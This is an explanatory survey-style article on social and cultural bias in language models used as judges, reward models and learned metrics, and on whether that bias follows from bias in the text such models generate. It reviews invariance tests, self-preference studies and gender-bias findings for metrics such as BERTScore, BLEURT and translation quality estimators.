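# Social and cultural bias in language models that evaluate generated text, and its relation to bias in the models that write it

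## Language models as generators and evaluators of text

A large language model is a program trained on very large collections of text to predict the words that come next. Most people encounter these models in chatbots that write text, like ChatGPT and Claude. The same models also grade answers, rank summaries and score translations, whether a person or another model wrote them. A model is a *generator* when it writes text and an *evaluator* when it scores or ranks text.

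Researchers have extensively documented that language models reproduce social stereotypes in the text they write. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) surveys evidence that models attach negative sentiment to some groups, complete sentences with stereotypes and handle some dialects badly. It is a separate empirical question whether the same stereotypes and cultural preferences appear when a model scores text, since a model could avoid a stereotype in its own writing and still reward it in someone else's, or the reverse.

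*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) calls scoring by language models the "dominant evaluation paradigm" for language models. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) lists building benchmarks, selecting data and comparing models among the uses of such scoring. In training, scores also determine which answers a model learns to give.

### Judges, reward models and learned metrics

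A *judge* is a general language model prompted to assess text. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes the procedure as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where the model P receives the text x joined to a context C, usually a template with instructions, and generates an evaluation E. In one common format, the template gives criteria and a scale, often 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, and the judge scores a single text. In the other, the template contains two texts, such as two summaries of a news article, and the judge answers "Summary 0" or "Summary 1"; some templates also permit a tie. According to Gu and colleagues, judges agree better with human raters when they choose between two texts than when they score texts one at a time, but the order of the two texts becomes another source of error. In both formats the judge generates its verdict as text, and small changes to the template can change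 that verdict.

A *reward model* gives no verdict in words. Its developers take a pretrained language model and, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, add a small layer that turns the model's final internal state into one number. They then train it on *preference data*, pairs of answers to the same prompt with a label for the better one. The usual training rule, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the scores r(A) and r(B) into a predicted probability that people prefer answer A:

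P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Training adjusts the scores so that the choices people made become more probable. If two scores differ by 0.5, the formula gives the higher-scoring answer a 62% chance of being chosen; if they differ by 2, the chance is 88%. Because the probability depends only on the difference, adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing, so the scores of answers to different prompts are not guaranteed to share a zero point.

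*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) built a reward model of this kind by training Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, on human preference pairs. Such models are used mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training stage in which a generator writes answers and learns to produce more of those that score highly. Researchers test reward models on benchmarks such as *RewardBench 2* (2025), where the model must score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds a quarter of the time.

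A *learned metric* uses a language model to measure text quality automatically. The earlier metrics BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that a candidate text shares with a reference text, so they penalise good paraphrases. BERTScore uses the language model BERT to turn the words of both texts into vectors (lists of numbers that reflect meaning in context) and measures how closely the vectors match. BLEURT predicts a quality score directly. BARTScore uses the probability that the model BART assigns to the text, on the assumption that good text is more probable. *A Survey on Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) sorts these designs into matching, regression and generation.

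Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) report in *Leveraging Large Language Models for NLG Evaluation* that prompted judges generally correlate better with human ratings than the metrics do. However, the metrics are much faster. On the same hardware, BERTScore scored about 38 summaries a second, while a judge based on GPT-4 scored about 1.5.

### Social bias and other scoring errors

Gallegos and colleagues define a social group as a part of the population that shares an identity trait, such as age, religion or national origin. They define social bias as unequal treatment or outcomes between such groups that stem from historical and structural differences in power. A simpler definition, which is easier to apply to scores, is a systematic difference in treatment or portrayal that depends on the social group rather than the relevant facts. It includes scores that favour women as well as scores that favour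 men, without specifying which do more harm. *Generator bias* is social bias in what a model writes, and *evaluator bias* is social bias in the scores or choices a model gives when it evaluates text.

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) defines a stereotype as an "over-generalized belief about a particular group of people". The belief need not be negative. One of the paper's examples is that Asians are good at maths, and a sentiment classifier labelled only 41% of the stereotypes collected as negative. Gallegos and colleagues use the word only for negative generalisations, which would exclude the maths example. The broader definition suits evaluators better, because a judge that gives text a higher score for a flattering stereotype is still scoring the group rather than the text.

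Most of the errors that researchers have catalogued in judges do not involve social groups. Position bias is a preference for text in a certain position. Gu and colleagues describe a case in which Vicuna-13B, a small open model, could beat ChatGPT, with ChatGPT as the judge, because Vicuna's answers came second. Length bias is a preference for longer or shorter answers regardless of quality. Self-preference is an evaluator's tendency to favour its own text or that of closely related models. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) attributes this tendency to familiarity, since evaluators rate predictable text more highly. These biases vary considerably in size. Among 21 judges, Norman and colleagues found severe position bias in two that are in commercial use, but very little length bias in any of them, at least under the single pairwise prompt they tried.

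These errors can look like social bias or hide it. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) had six models choose between two candidates with identical qualifications and different demographic traits. All six tended to favour the candidate listed first. The main runs always listed the privileged candidate first, which can make a model look biased towards privilege when it is not. Averaged over both orders, the models' choices favoured the marginalised candidate.

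The two families of error are also harder to separate than the lists suggest. Li and colleagues count self-preference among the errors specific to evaluation, while Gu and colleagues group it with the biases that language models show in any task.

### Four ways a group can enter an evaluation

The text may describe a member of the group. For example, a judge might grade two short stories that differ only in whether the surgeon is "he" or "she".

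The prompt may state that the author belongs to a particular group. For example, a model judge might grade the same essay twice, once with a note that the author is a student from Norway and once with a note that the author is a student from Nigeria.

The wording may be in the group's dialect or language. A judge might compare an answer in African-American English with the same answer in Standard American English. Gallegos and colleagues give the example "he woke af", which software fails to recognise as English more often than its standard equivalent.

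An evaluator may also judge whether a text is biased. Bhargava and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to label each model's answer about the two candidates as favouring the privileged one, the marginalised one or neither.

Tests for bias differ in how much of the text they hold constant. Adding a note about the author leaves the text unchanged, so a systematic change in the score must come from the note. Swapping a pronoun changes a word or two. Rewriting an answer in another dialect changes much of the wording, so the tester has to show that both versions are equally good. When the model's task is to detect bias, the natural check is to compare its labels with people's. On 720 items, a human annotator who could not see Claude Opus 4.8's labels agreed with 98.8% of them. Labeling insinuation is harder than this task, which was fairly easy because the judge only had to compare concrete outcomes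 for two candidates and could ignore tone.

### The invariance test and its limits

The usual test for evaluator bias rests on *minimal pairs*, two inputs that differ only in the feature under test. Let s be the score, x an input and T a change to a feature that has no bearing on quality, such as the surgeon's pronoun. A fair evaluator then satisfies

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

where E is the average over the test inputs and over any randomness in the evaluator. The difference between the two sides is the *score gap*. Gallegos and colleagues call the underlying property invariance. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), which concerns judges of software code, defines judge bias in general as a systematic violation of invariance through irrelevant cues. For a judge that has to choose between the two members of a pair, the counterpart is a choice rate of 50%, with both orders counted equally.

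Because the equation compares averages, it can hold even when the judge treats individual pairs unequally. Suppose a judge scores stories about female nurses one point higher than stories about male nurses, and does the reverse for engineers. If the test has as many nurse pairs as engineer pairs, the average score gap between genders is zero, even though the judge followed the stereotype in every pair. A tester who reports only one number for gender would miss this bias.

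When a reward model scores two versions of a text that differ in the group mentioned, the scores are comparable if the group appears in the answer. If it appears in the prompt, as when a user states a nationality, a gap between the two scores may mean little by itself, because the Bradley–Terry rule sets no common zero point across prompts. A sounder test is to score the same two answers under both prompts and check whether the difference between their scores changes.

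The more serious difficulty is deciding whether a feature is irrelevant. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which a person's group matters. The US military draft applies to men and not to women, so a correct statement about a man's obligations can become false when the pronoun changes. A shop that bans headwear may refuse a baseball cap at an interview, but US law requires it to reasonably accommodate a hijab. An evaluator that gives both versions of such an answer the same mark passes the invariance test but is wrong about one of them. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks the paper reviews, 32 use identical treatment as the standard.

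The right score in those cases depends on law, but in others it depends on values and is itself disputed. Wang and colleagues say that calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one, but acknowledge that users of their benchmark may prefer other values. Bhargava and colleagues aim for equal treatment of equally qualified candidates, though they acknowledge that on some theories of justice a tie should go to the marginalised candidate. They also show that the wording of the task matters. A model may properly mention discrimination when predicting who is *likely* to get a job, but deciding who *should* get it is a different task.

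Models may also give equal scores as a shortcut. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models often treat groups equally because this is simpler than working out whether a difference matters. One example contrasts efforts to raise the representation of Black Americans among college teachers, where the group is clearly under-represented, with similar efforts among sewing machine operators, where it is not. Making the models decide whether the group was relevant before answering gave the best results on questions that called for a distinction in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test set. That measure does not penalise a model for drawing distinctions everywhere, so the result supports only part of the argument.

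Subjective tasks may have no single correct score. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) argues that on these tasks it also matters whose judgments the evaluating model reproduces. The model's scores could be unaffected by the author's identity and still reflect the taste of one group of readers.

### StereoSet, Winogender and BBQ

StereoSet is one of three test sets from earlier research on bias that recur in this literature. Each item pairs a context, such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with a stereotypical continuation (*soft*), an anti-stereotypical one (*determined*) and an unrelated one (*fish*). The bias score is the percentage of items in which a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotype than to the anti-stereotype. The ideal score is 50.

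*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced the 720 Winogender sentences. Each contains a person identified by occupation, a second person and a pronoun. In one example, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late". A system has to work out whom the pronoun refers to, and its answer should stay the same when "she" becomes "he" or "they".

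*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains 58,492 multiple-choice items about people from different groups. For example, an item might describe a girl and a boy who stay behind after a maths class and ask "Who is bad at math?" Each item has an "unknown" option, which is correct for the half of the items that give too little information to answer. The other half add a passage that settles the answer, so they test whether a model follows a stereotype despite the facts.

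StereoSet and Winogender have known flaws. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) reports considerable noise in StereoSet, and *WinoPron* (2024) faults Winogender for treating different grammatical cases of a pronoun as equivalent. Rudinger and colleagues warn that their Winogender sentences can demonstrate gender bias but cannot prove its absence. None of the three test sets originally involves a quality score, so researchers have to adapt them to test an evaluator. Wang and colleagues, for instance, turned BBQ items into questions about which of two answers would be the more harmful assumption.

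### Expectations in place of measurements

Many of the claims surveys make about social bias in judges are predictions. Li and colleagues reason that because scoring is a form of generation, evaluators "may carry over biases" from generating text, including stereotypes about race, gender and religion. They list this as an open problem and give no data. Gu and colleagues write that bias against demographic groups "may appear" when judges give higher scores to stereotypical answers, and that judges "might score expressions from unfamiliar cultures poorly". Their experiment measures position bias and six other errors, none of them social. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) is one exception, measuring twelve judge biases that include gender and race.

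BiasScope, a method by Lai and colleagues, automatically searches for biases in a judge. A second model rewrites wrong answers to trigger a known bias, and the method uses the judge's mistakes to propose new ones. It counts a proposed bias as real if rewriting wrong answers to match it raises the judge's error rate on JudgeBench, a set of questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. The search starts from seven known biases, none of them social, including length, position and deference to authority.

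In a side experiment, Lai and colleagues started their search from five social biases instead. They describe each as something that judges "tend to" do, such as giving higher scores to answers that fit traditional gender roles, but these descriptions are definitions and are not based on measurements. One round of the search on three small judges found mostly preferences for length, detail and similar qualities. Lai and colleagues tentatively conclude that social biases have little effect on judges.

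The experiment cannot support that conclusion. The procedure discards any bias already in the starting library, so if a judge did reward gender stereotypes, the procedure would discard that finding as a duplicate. Questions about maths and code also give a judge few chances to show stereotypes about people.

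## How bias in writing and bias in scoring could be connected

Some surveys predict that evaluators will carry stereotypes over from text generation. This prediction is based on the assumption that the two biases have one source. At least two other possibilities lead to different predictions.

Bias in writing and bias in scoring could have a *shared cause*, in which a model learns stereotypes from its training text and draws on them both when it writes and when it scores. If so, the two biases should favour the same groups, and the models that write the most stereotyped text should also give the most stereotyped scores. Weakening the stereotypes inside the model should reduce both biases.

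Under *partial inheritance*, the stereotypes come from the base model, but later training changes how much they affect each task. If a developer trains a chatbot to avoid stereotypes in its answers but never trains it on grading, its scores may keep a bias that its writing has lost. The pattern of bias across groups should still be similar in writing and scoring, though the strength differs. Two evaluators built from the same base model should become less alike in their biases if their preference data differ. Almost any moderate correlation between writing bias and scoring bias fits this hypothesis, so testing it requires evidence about a particular stage of training.

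If the biases have *separate causes*, evaluator bias comes from something that plays no part in writing, such as the wording of a grading template. How a model writes would then not predict how it scores, even with perfect measurements. Preference data are hard to classify as a separate or shared cause. If the people who labelled the pairs favoured stereotyped answers, a reward model could learn that preference independently of its base model, but a chatbot trained on the same labels would learn it too.

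### Four meanings of "a distinct problem"

Evaluator bias can differ from generator bias in some or all of its cause, measurement, remedy and harm. If a base model associates surgeons with men, it may write stories about male surgeons and also give such stories higher scores. The two biases then have the same cause, but they may need different remedies, because training the model to vary the pronouns in its stories may not change its scores. The developer would have to measure the scores separately to notice this, since the stories would now look fair. The harms also differ, because a stereotyped story affects its readers, whereas a grade based on the stereotype can take marks from a human author who never used the model. A reward model with the same bias could pass it on to every generator trained on its scores.

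### Scoring a text by the probability of writing it

In one type of evaluator the two biases cannot come apart. Like BARTScore, the metrics T5Score and GPTScore use a text's probability as its score. Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, write the common rule as

Score(h) = Σ w_t · log p(h_t | h_<t, S)

where h_t is the token (a word or part of a word) at position t, h_<t is everything before it, and S is an accompanying text, either the source article or a human-written reference. The weights w_t are normally equal.

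Suppose two stories are identical up to the last word, and the model gives the stereotyped ending a probability of 0.06 and its counterpart 0.03. The terms for all the earlier words cancel. With weights of 1, the score gap is

ln 0.06 − ln 0.03 = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

If a language model gives a stereotyped ending twice the probability of another ending, a generator that samples from the model writes the stereotyped ending twice as often. A metric that uses the model's log probabilities as scores rates the stereotyped ending higher by the logarithm of that same ratio, so the two biases are identical by construction. The same holds for StereoSet, where a model's bias score is also the percentage of items in which a metric built on its probabilities would rate the stereotype higher.

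The size of the gap still depends on how the metric combines its terms. If it averages over a text of 20 tokens, the gap shrinks to about 0.035. If the differing word comes early, it may also make every later word more or less probable. The identity also holds only if the evaluator and the generator condition on the same input. For example, a summariser conditions on an article, so a metric that scores the summary against a human reference computes a different probability.

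Liu and colleagues' experiment fits this last point. They had 20 evaluators of this type score machine-written summaries of 500 articles from each of two news collections. The evaluators tended to give inflated scores to summaries written by the same underlying model, especially when the evaluator and the writer also matched in size and fine-tuning data. The effect was much clearer when the evaluators were given the article but no reference summary, in which case the score is the evaluator's probability of writing that summary. Length complicates the result, since BART-based evaluators gave higher scores to long summaries and T5-based evaluators gave higher scores to short ones.

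### Why judges and reward models can differ

A prompted judge computes the probability of a verdict, such as "A", given a template that contains the texts. This calculation does not require the verdict to agree with the probability the model assigns to the texts themselves. A model can assign a stereotyped ending twice the probability of its counterpart and still rate the two stories as equally good. It can also favor one of two equally probable endings, for instance because the template specifies a "realistic" story.

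A reward model differs in another way, because its scores also depend on the labels in its preference data. If the labels favour answers without stereotypes, a stereotype can lower the reward even though it raises the probability of the text. If the labels have little to do with stereotypes, they provide little signal for removing the base model's associations, which may still affect the scores.

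*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* reports that discriminative judges, which developers train for evaluation, react more strongly to gender and race cues than general models prompted to judge. Discriminative judges trained on larger and better-curated preference data were more robust to bias cues overall. Both results suggest that later training matters, as we would expect if judges inherit only part of their bias from the base model. But comparing finished models cannot separate the effect of preference data from that of the base model, and specialised judges may differ from general ones in both.

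The format of the question also changes how much bias a test finds. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave models the same content as isolated and comparative questions. In a simplified example, the isolated version asks whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher and, in a separate prompt, whether it should hire James. The comparative version asks which of the two it should hire. Their measure of preference runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for equal treatment. On RedditBias, a set of paired stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, Llama 3.1 70B had a gender preference of 0.75 when it had to choose and about 0.13 when it judged each sentence alone. Similar gaps appeared across the ten main models, though their size varied widely with the test set. The gaps disappeared when the prompt contained enough information to settle the answer.

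One likely reason is that a yes/no answer hides small preferences. A model that answers "yes" for both Mary and James shows no gap, but when it must pick one, even a slight preference can decide every item. If a tester measures writing with open-ended stories and scoring with forced choices, the model may look far more biased as an evaluator because of the format. Having it grade stories one at a time on a five-point scale could give the opposite impression.

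### Self-preference as an indirect route

An evaluator could also reward stereotypes without preferring any social group, if it prefers its own writing style. Suppose one model makes the chief executive a man in 80% of its stories, and another does so in 50%. When the first model evaluates stories, it adds 0.3 points to each one in its own style, whatever the executive's gender. If it scores equal numbers of stories from both models, its own stories make up 62% of those with male executives but only 29% of those with female ones. Stories with male executives therefore score about 0.1 points higher on average.

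A minimal-pair test would find no bias here, because both members of a pair have the same style. It could find bias if self-preference is a preference for familiar text rather than for the evaluator's own style. A story about a male executive may be more predictable to the model than the same story about a woman, and the evaluator would then score it higher.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that models favour their own text because they can recognize it. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles, and GPT-4 identified its own with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries better or worse, the models' preference for those summaries rose and fell roughly with their accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation does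 not prove that recognition causes the preference.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) suggest in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that models favour their own answers because the text is familiar to them. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time, but when people preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. Most of the judges they could test favoured answers with low perplexity, meaning text that is more predictable to the model, more than people did. This preference was similar whether or not the judge had written the answer. Prompted judging would then partly resemble probability-based scoring. However, GPT-4, which had the largest bias, was not tested for this because its perplexities were not available.

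Familiarity does not seem to fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares judges' own outputs with other models' outputs at similar perplexity, using a ratio in which 1 means no self-preference. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark, but only 1.03 on a health benchmark. On the coding benchmark, it reached 1.88 for outputs that the judges correctly identified as their own.

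#### How much self-preference is bias

A model that writes better answers than others should prefer its own. To separate this justified preference from bias, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths, factual and coding questions with checkable answers, and looked at cases where exactly one of two answers was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model tested, chose its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. Much of the self-preference in capable models is legitimate in this sense. But when Qwen's own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer in 86% of cases.

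*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that even that second figure overstates the bias. A judge that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell which answer is right, whoever wrote it. The researchers therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked how often the judge chose the replacement. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline. In a repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' summary test, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries less often than other models' inferior summaries. Some self-preference above the baseline remained elsewhere, notably in larger Qwen models.

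Self-preference that answer quality doesn't explain may be larger for the kind of text in which stereotypes appear. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) adjusted nine judges' scores for human ratings of the same answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. The GPT and Claude judges also overrated answers from other models in their families. Most models showed more self-preference on open-ended questions than on summaries.

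A judge's preference for its own answers comes partly from their style. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measured how far the win rate a judge gave its own answers exceeded the rate a panel of other models gave them. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the excess fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points after a third model rewrote both sets of answers in one style. In another comparison, the excess was 25.6 points for the base version and 0.2 for the chat version. Later training may have removed most of the preference, but the two versions also judged different answers, and only the base version saw two worked examples in its prompt.

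The preference may also be common to language models in general. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by the same five models. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77% to 95% of trials, while people chose GPT-4's in 36%. After accounting for each writer's general appeal and each judge's leaning towards model-written text, models chose their own descriptions 1.9 percentage points more often, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and the five models date from 2024 or earlier.

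If that result holds for stories and essays, stereotypes common in model-written text would benefit from the models' shared preferences even if a judge were replaced with another developer's model. None of these experiments measured stereotypes, however, so it remains an inference that self-preference leads to social bias.

### Does bias in a pretrained model predict bias in its uses?

Researchers had earlier disagreed about a similar question for applications in general. They had developed measures of *intrinsic* bias, meaning stereotyped associations inside a pretrained model, and hoped that reducing it would reduce bias in the systems built on that model.

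In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether bias in word embeddings predicts bias in the systems trained on them. Word embeddings are an earlier technology that gives each word one fixed vector. The intrinsic measure of bias was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks, for instance, whether male words lie closer to career words than female words do. The researchers raised and lowered this bias and trained a new system on each version of the embeddings, either to work out whom a pronoun refers to or to detect hate speech. They then measured whether the system made more errors for one group than for another. Across hundreds of systems, they found no correlation between the two measures that held in all conditions. With one type of embedding, the pronoun task showed a moderate positive correlation,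 while some hate speech experiments showed a negative one.

This is evidence against using WEAT to predict bias in applications. It is weaker evidence that the biases have separate causes, because WEAT measures distances between words and the application tests measure differences in error rates. A change in one may not necessarily produce a proportional change in the other, even if both depend on the same association.

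Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, removed that mismatch by using the same measure on both sides. They gave four language models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun. For each occupation, they calculated how much more often the model linked it to "he" than to "she", once from the model's probabilities for the next words and once from its answers to a multiple-choice prompt. Across 40 occupations, the two results correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. On BBQ questions, the lowest correlations were about 0.98 for age but only 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation.

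The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest because they asked different questions. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues asked whether a *system* with more intrinsic bias also has more application bias. Sivakumar and colleagues asked whether the *occupations* that a model treats most unequally stay the same from one task to the next. This second correlation can be nearly perfect even when the overall amount of bias changes greatly. In Llama 3 70B, average bias fell from 22% to 10% with a simple prompt, but the ranking of occupations barely changed. If bias is partly inherited, its pattern should stay stable in this way while its size changes. However, the tasks Sivakumar and colleagues compared were very similar, with the same sentences and the same question, and they make no causal claim.

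A more recent experiment, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), comes closer to evaluation. It tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some of which signal an elite background. The models first divided 100 probability points among levels of social status for each surname. They then scored applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, seeing each profile under different surnames with the same qualifications. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones, but scored applicants with either kind of surname practically equally. In five of the eight models, the score gap between elite and common surnames was demonstrably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Across models, the correlation between this gap and how strongly the model associated surnames with status was 0.20.

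The near-zero score gaps show that a model can have a strong association without using it when it scores, at least when the profile contains real evidence. The correlation shows much less, because with eight models the 95% interval around 0.20 runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, which is compatible with a strong relation or with none. If most models have almost no score gap, most of the variation in the gap between models may also be noise.

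### What measurement error does to a correlation

Noise in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero. The *reliability* of a test is the share of the variation in its results that reflects real differences and not chance. One way to estimate it is to split the test items in half and see whether both halves rank the models similarly. If the errors in two tests are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

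Suppose generator bias and evaluator bias have a true correlation of 0.8 across models, and the writing and scoring tests have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. The expected measured correlation is then 0.8 × √0.30, or about 0.44. Even if the two biases were perfectly correlated, it would be only about 0.55. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.44 at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 40 models, far more than most of these studies include.

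Such reliabilities are plausible. In the experiment that Żatuchin re-analysed, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries over human ones in 54%, 66% and 70% of valid trials in three runs of the same test. Human ratings are noisy too. Spiliopoulou and colleagues' trained raters had an average agreement of 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Averaging three raters, as these researchers did, would raise a single-rater reliability of 0.28 to about 0.54. However, alpha can be misleadingly low when nearly all ratings are high, as they were here, and all three raters gave the same score 81% of the time.

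The formula will not make every weak correlation strong, and its result may be imprecise because researchers have to estimate the reliabilities. Dividing by a small, uncertain number gives a large, uncertain result. The errors in the two tests may also be related. If the writing test and the scoring test use the same templates, an odd phrase can push both results in the same direction and make the correlation too high. Even an accurate correlation of 0.8 would not show that the bias came from the base model, because preference data with stereotyped labels could by itself produce the same bias in a chatbot's writing and a reward model's scores.

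## Tests that change the group a text describes

The most direct way to test an evaluator for social bias is to change the group a text describes and score it again. The first systematic studies of this kind, in 2022, examined learned metrics. Later studies applied the method to translation scoring, reward models and LLM judges.

### Learned metrics

*BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) tested metrics that compare a candidate text with a human-written reference. One reference reads "The CEO helped the nurse because the nurse needed help". One candidate replaces the second "the nurse" with "she", and the other replaces it with "he". The reference doesn't state the nurse's gender, so both candidates should get the same score. On a scale of 0 to 100, BERTScore gave the candidate with "she" 72.5 and the one with "he" 53.4.

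The test contained 396 gender pairs, adapted from sentences about stereotypically male and female occupations, and 547 pairs on race, religion, age, physical appearance and socioeconomic status. Five metrics built on language models had average gender gaps of 7 to 21 points. Five older metrics that count matching words or characters, including BLEU and ROUGE, had gaps below 1.3. The older metrics did worse on age and socioeconomic status because those swaps changed more of the wording, and they react to any change in wording.

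For N pairs with scores s₁ and s₂, the study defined bias as the average absolute difference:

Bias = (1/N) Σ |s₁ − s₂|

This measure ignores the direction of each difference, so opposite differences cannot cancel out. But a metric that reacted erratically to pronouns would also get a high value, even if it favoured the stereotype in exactly half of the pairs. The averages therefore show that the metrics are sensitive to gender, while the evidence that they reward a stereotype comes only from individual examples, like the one about the nurse.

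How a metric used its language model mattered more than which model it used. When both metrics used BERT-base, BERTScore had a gender gap of 8.7 points and BLEURT had a gap of 30.0. BERTScore only matches word vectors, whereas BLEURT's developers fine-tuned it to predict human ratings. The researchers suspect that this fine-tuning added to the bias BERT already had. If so, part of BLEURT's bias comes from its training as an evaluator, which plays no role in writing text. However, the study rescaled each metric's scores to run from 0 to 100, so the size of a gap also depends on how widely that metric's scores vary.

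BARTScore had a smaller gap. The version in the study averages the probability of the candidate given the reference and the probability of the reference given the candidate. Most of its gender bias came from the probability of the candidate, the component in which evaluator bias and generator bias are identical by construction.

The researchers then tried two ways of reducing gender bias. First, they replaced BERT-large with a version that other researchers had pretrained on text with swapped gender words. The gap fell from 4.4 to 2.1 points for BERTScore and from 6.7 to 1.9 for MoverScore, another metric that matches word vectors. Since the rest of each metric stayed the same, this is fairly good evidence that much of the bias in these two metrics came from the language model.

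The study's other method used *adapters*, small trainable layers inserted into a language model whose own parameters stay fixed. Training pushed each metric to give a sentence and its gender-swapped version the same score against a neutral reference, while keeping its scores for ordinary text close to the original ones. The gap fell from 30.0 to 10.5 points for BLEURT, from 8.7 to 4.2 for BERTScore with BERT-base, and from 3.7 to 2.4 for BARTScore. BLEURT's correlation with human ratings of translations rose from 0.77 to 0.81, but BARTScore's correlation with ratings of summaries fell slightly. Because the language model's own parameters stay fixed, a developer could correct its scores without changing how it writes. The study trained adapters only for gender.

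#### Association tests and swapped captions

In *Social Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Gao and Wan (2022) adapted the Word Embedding Association Test to metrics. They replaced the distance between two word vectors with the score a metric gives one word or short sentence when comparing it with another.

The results depended heavily on the wording. BLEURT strongly associated male names with careers and female names with family when the test put the names in short sentences, with an effect size of 1.23. When the sentences used words like "man" and "girl" instead, the effect was 0.27 and not statistically significant. With the names alone, it was −0.82, also not significant. An association test can therefore indicate that a metric has learned some stereotypes, but a single result is weak evidence of how the metric will score real text.

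Gao and Wan's experiment with image captions was closer to ordinary use. They took captions that mentioned only men, swapped the gender words, and scored both versions against references that mentioned no gender. BLEURT scored the male version higher in at least 90% of pairs in both collections, which had 340 and 203 captions, while BERTScore did so in only 59% and 56% of pairs. BLEU and ROUGE always gave the two versions equal scores.

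In these pairs, the male caption was always the original and the female caption the edited copy. BLEURT's preference could partly be for unedited text, although swapping "man" for "woman" rarely makes a caption awkward. Starting from captions about women would have separated this effect from gender bias.

### Translation quality estimators

English often leaves a person's gender unspecified where other languages require a choice. A Spanish translator usually has to translate "the teacher" as either "el profesor" or "la profesora". *Quality estimators* score such translations against the English source, without a human reference translation, and developers use the scores to select training data and choose between candidate translations.

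In *Watching the Watchers*, Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) tested seven trained metrics and four judges on human translations that differed only in gendered words. When the source did not specify gender, most of these 11 estimators scored masculine translations above feminine ones in most of the eight target languages. In a test with three languages, most also scored gender-neutral translations below gendered ones. Among the CometKiwi metrics, and among the openly available judges, larger models favoured masculine forms more strongly.

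Mistral 7B, the smallest of the judges, treated masculine and feminine translations almost equally, scoring feminine ones 99.6% as high on average. But when the English sentence revealed the person's gender, it failed to score the correct form above the wrong one 74% of the time, often giving both the same score. It thus passed the invariance test largely because it did not distinguish between the two forms. A test with known right answers is needed to tell this insensitivity from fairness.

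On sentences with a stated gender, the trained metrics were mostly accurate but often made more errors about women than about men. CometKiwi 22 chose the wrong form in 11% of cases, and its error rate was 1.7 times as high for feminine sources as for masculine ones. In another test, the clue to the person's gender was in the preceding sentence. When CometKiwi 22 was also given a translation of that sentence, its total error rate fell from 28% to 19%, but nearly all of the improvement was on masculine sources. The ratio of errors on women to errors on men rose from 0.84 to 6.68, so the set-up with the lower total error rate was the more unequal one.

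#### Effects on filtering and decoding

The preference for masculine forms affects training data when developers discard translations that score below a threshold. For English–Italian translations with no gender specified in the source, a cut-off of 0.8 on CometKiwi 23 XXL kept 75% of the masculine versions but only 63% of the feminine ones. A translation system trained on the remaining data would be trained on fewer feminine forms, even though the feminine versions were as valid as the masculine ones.

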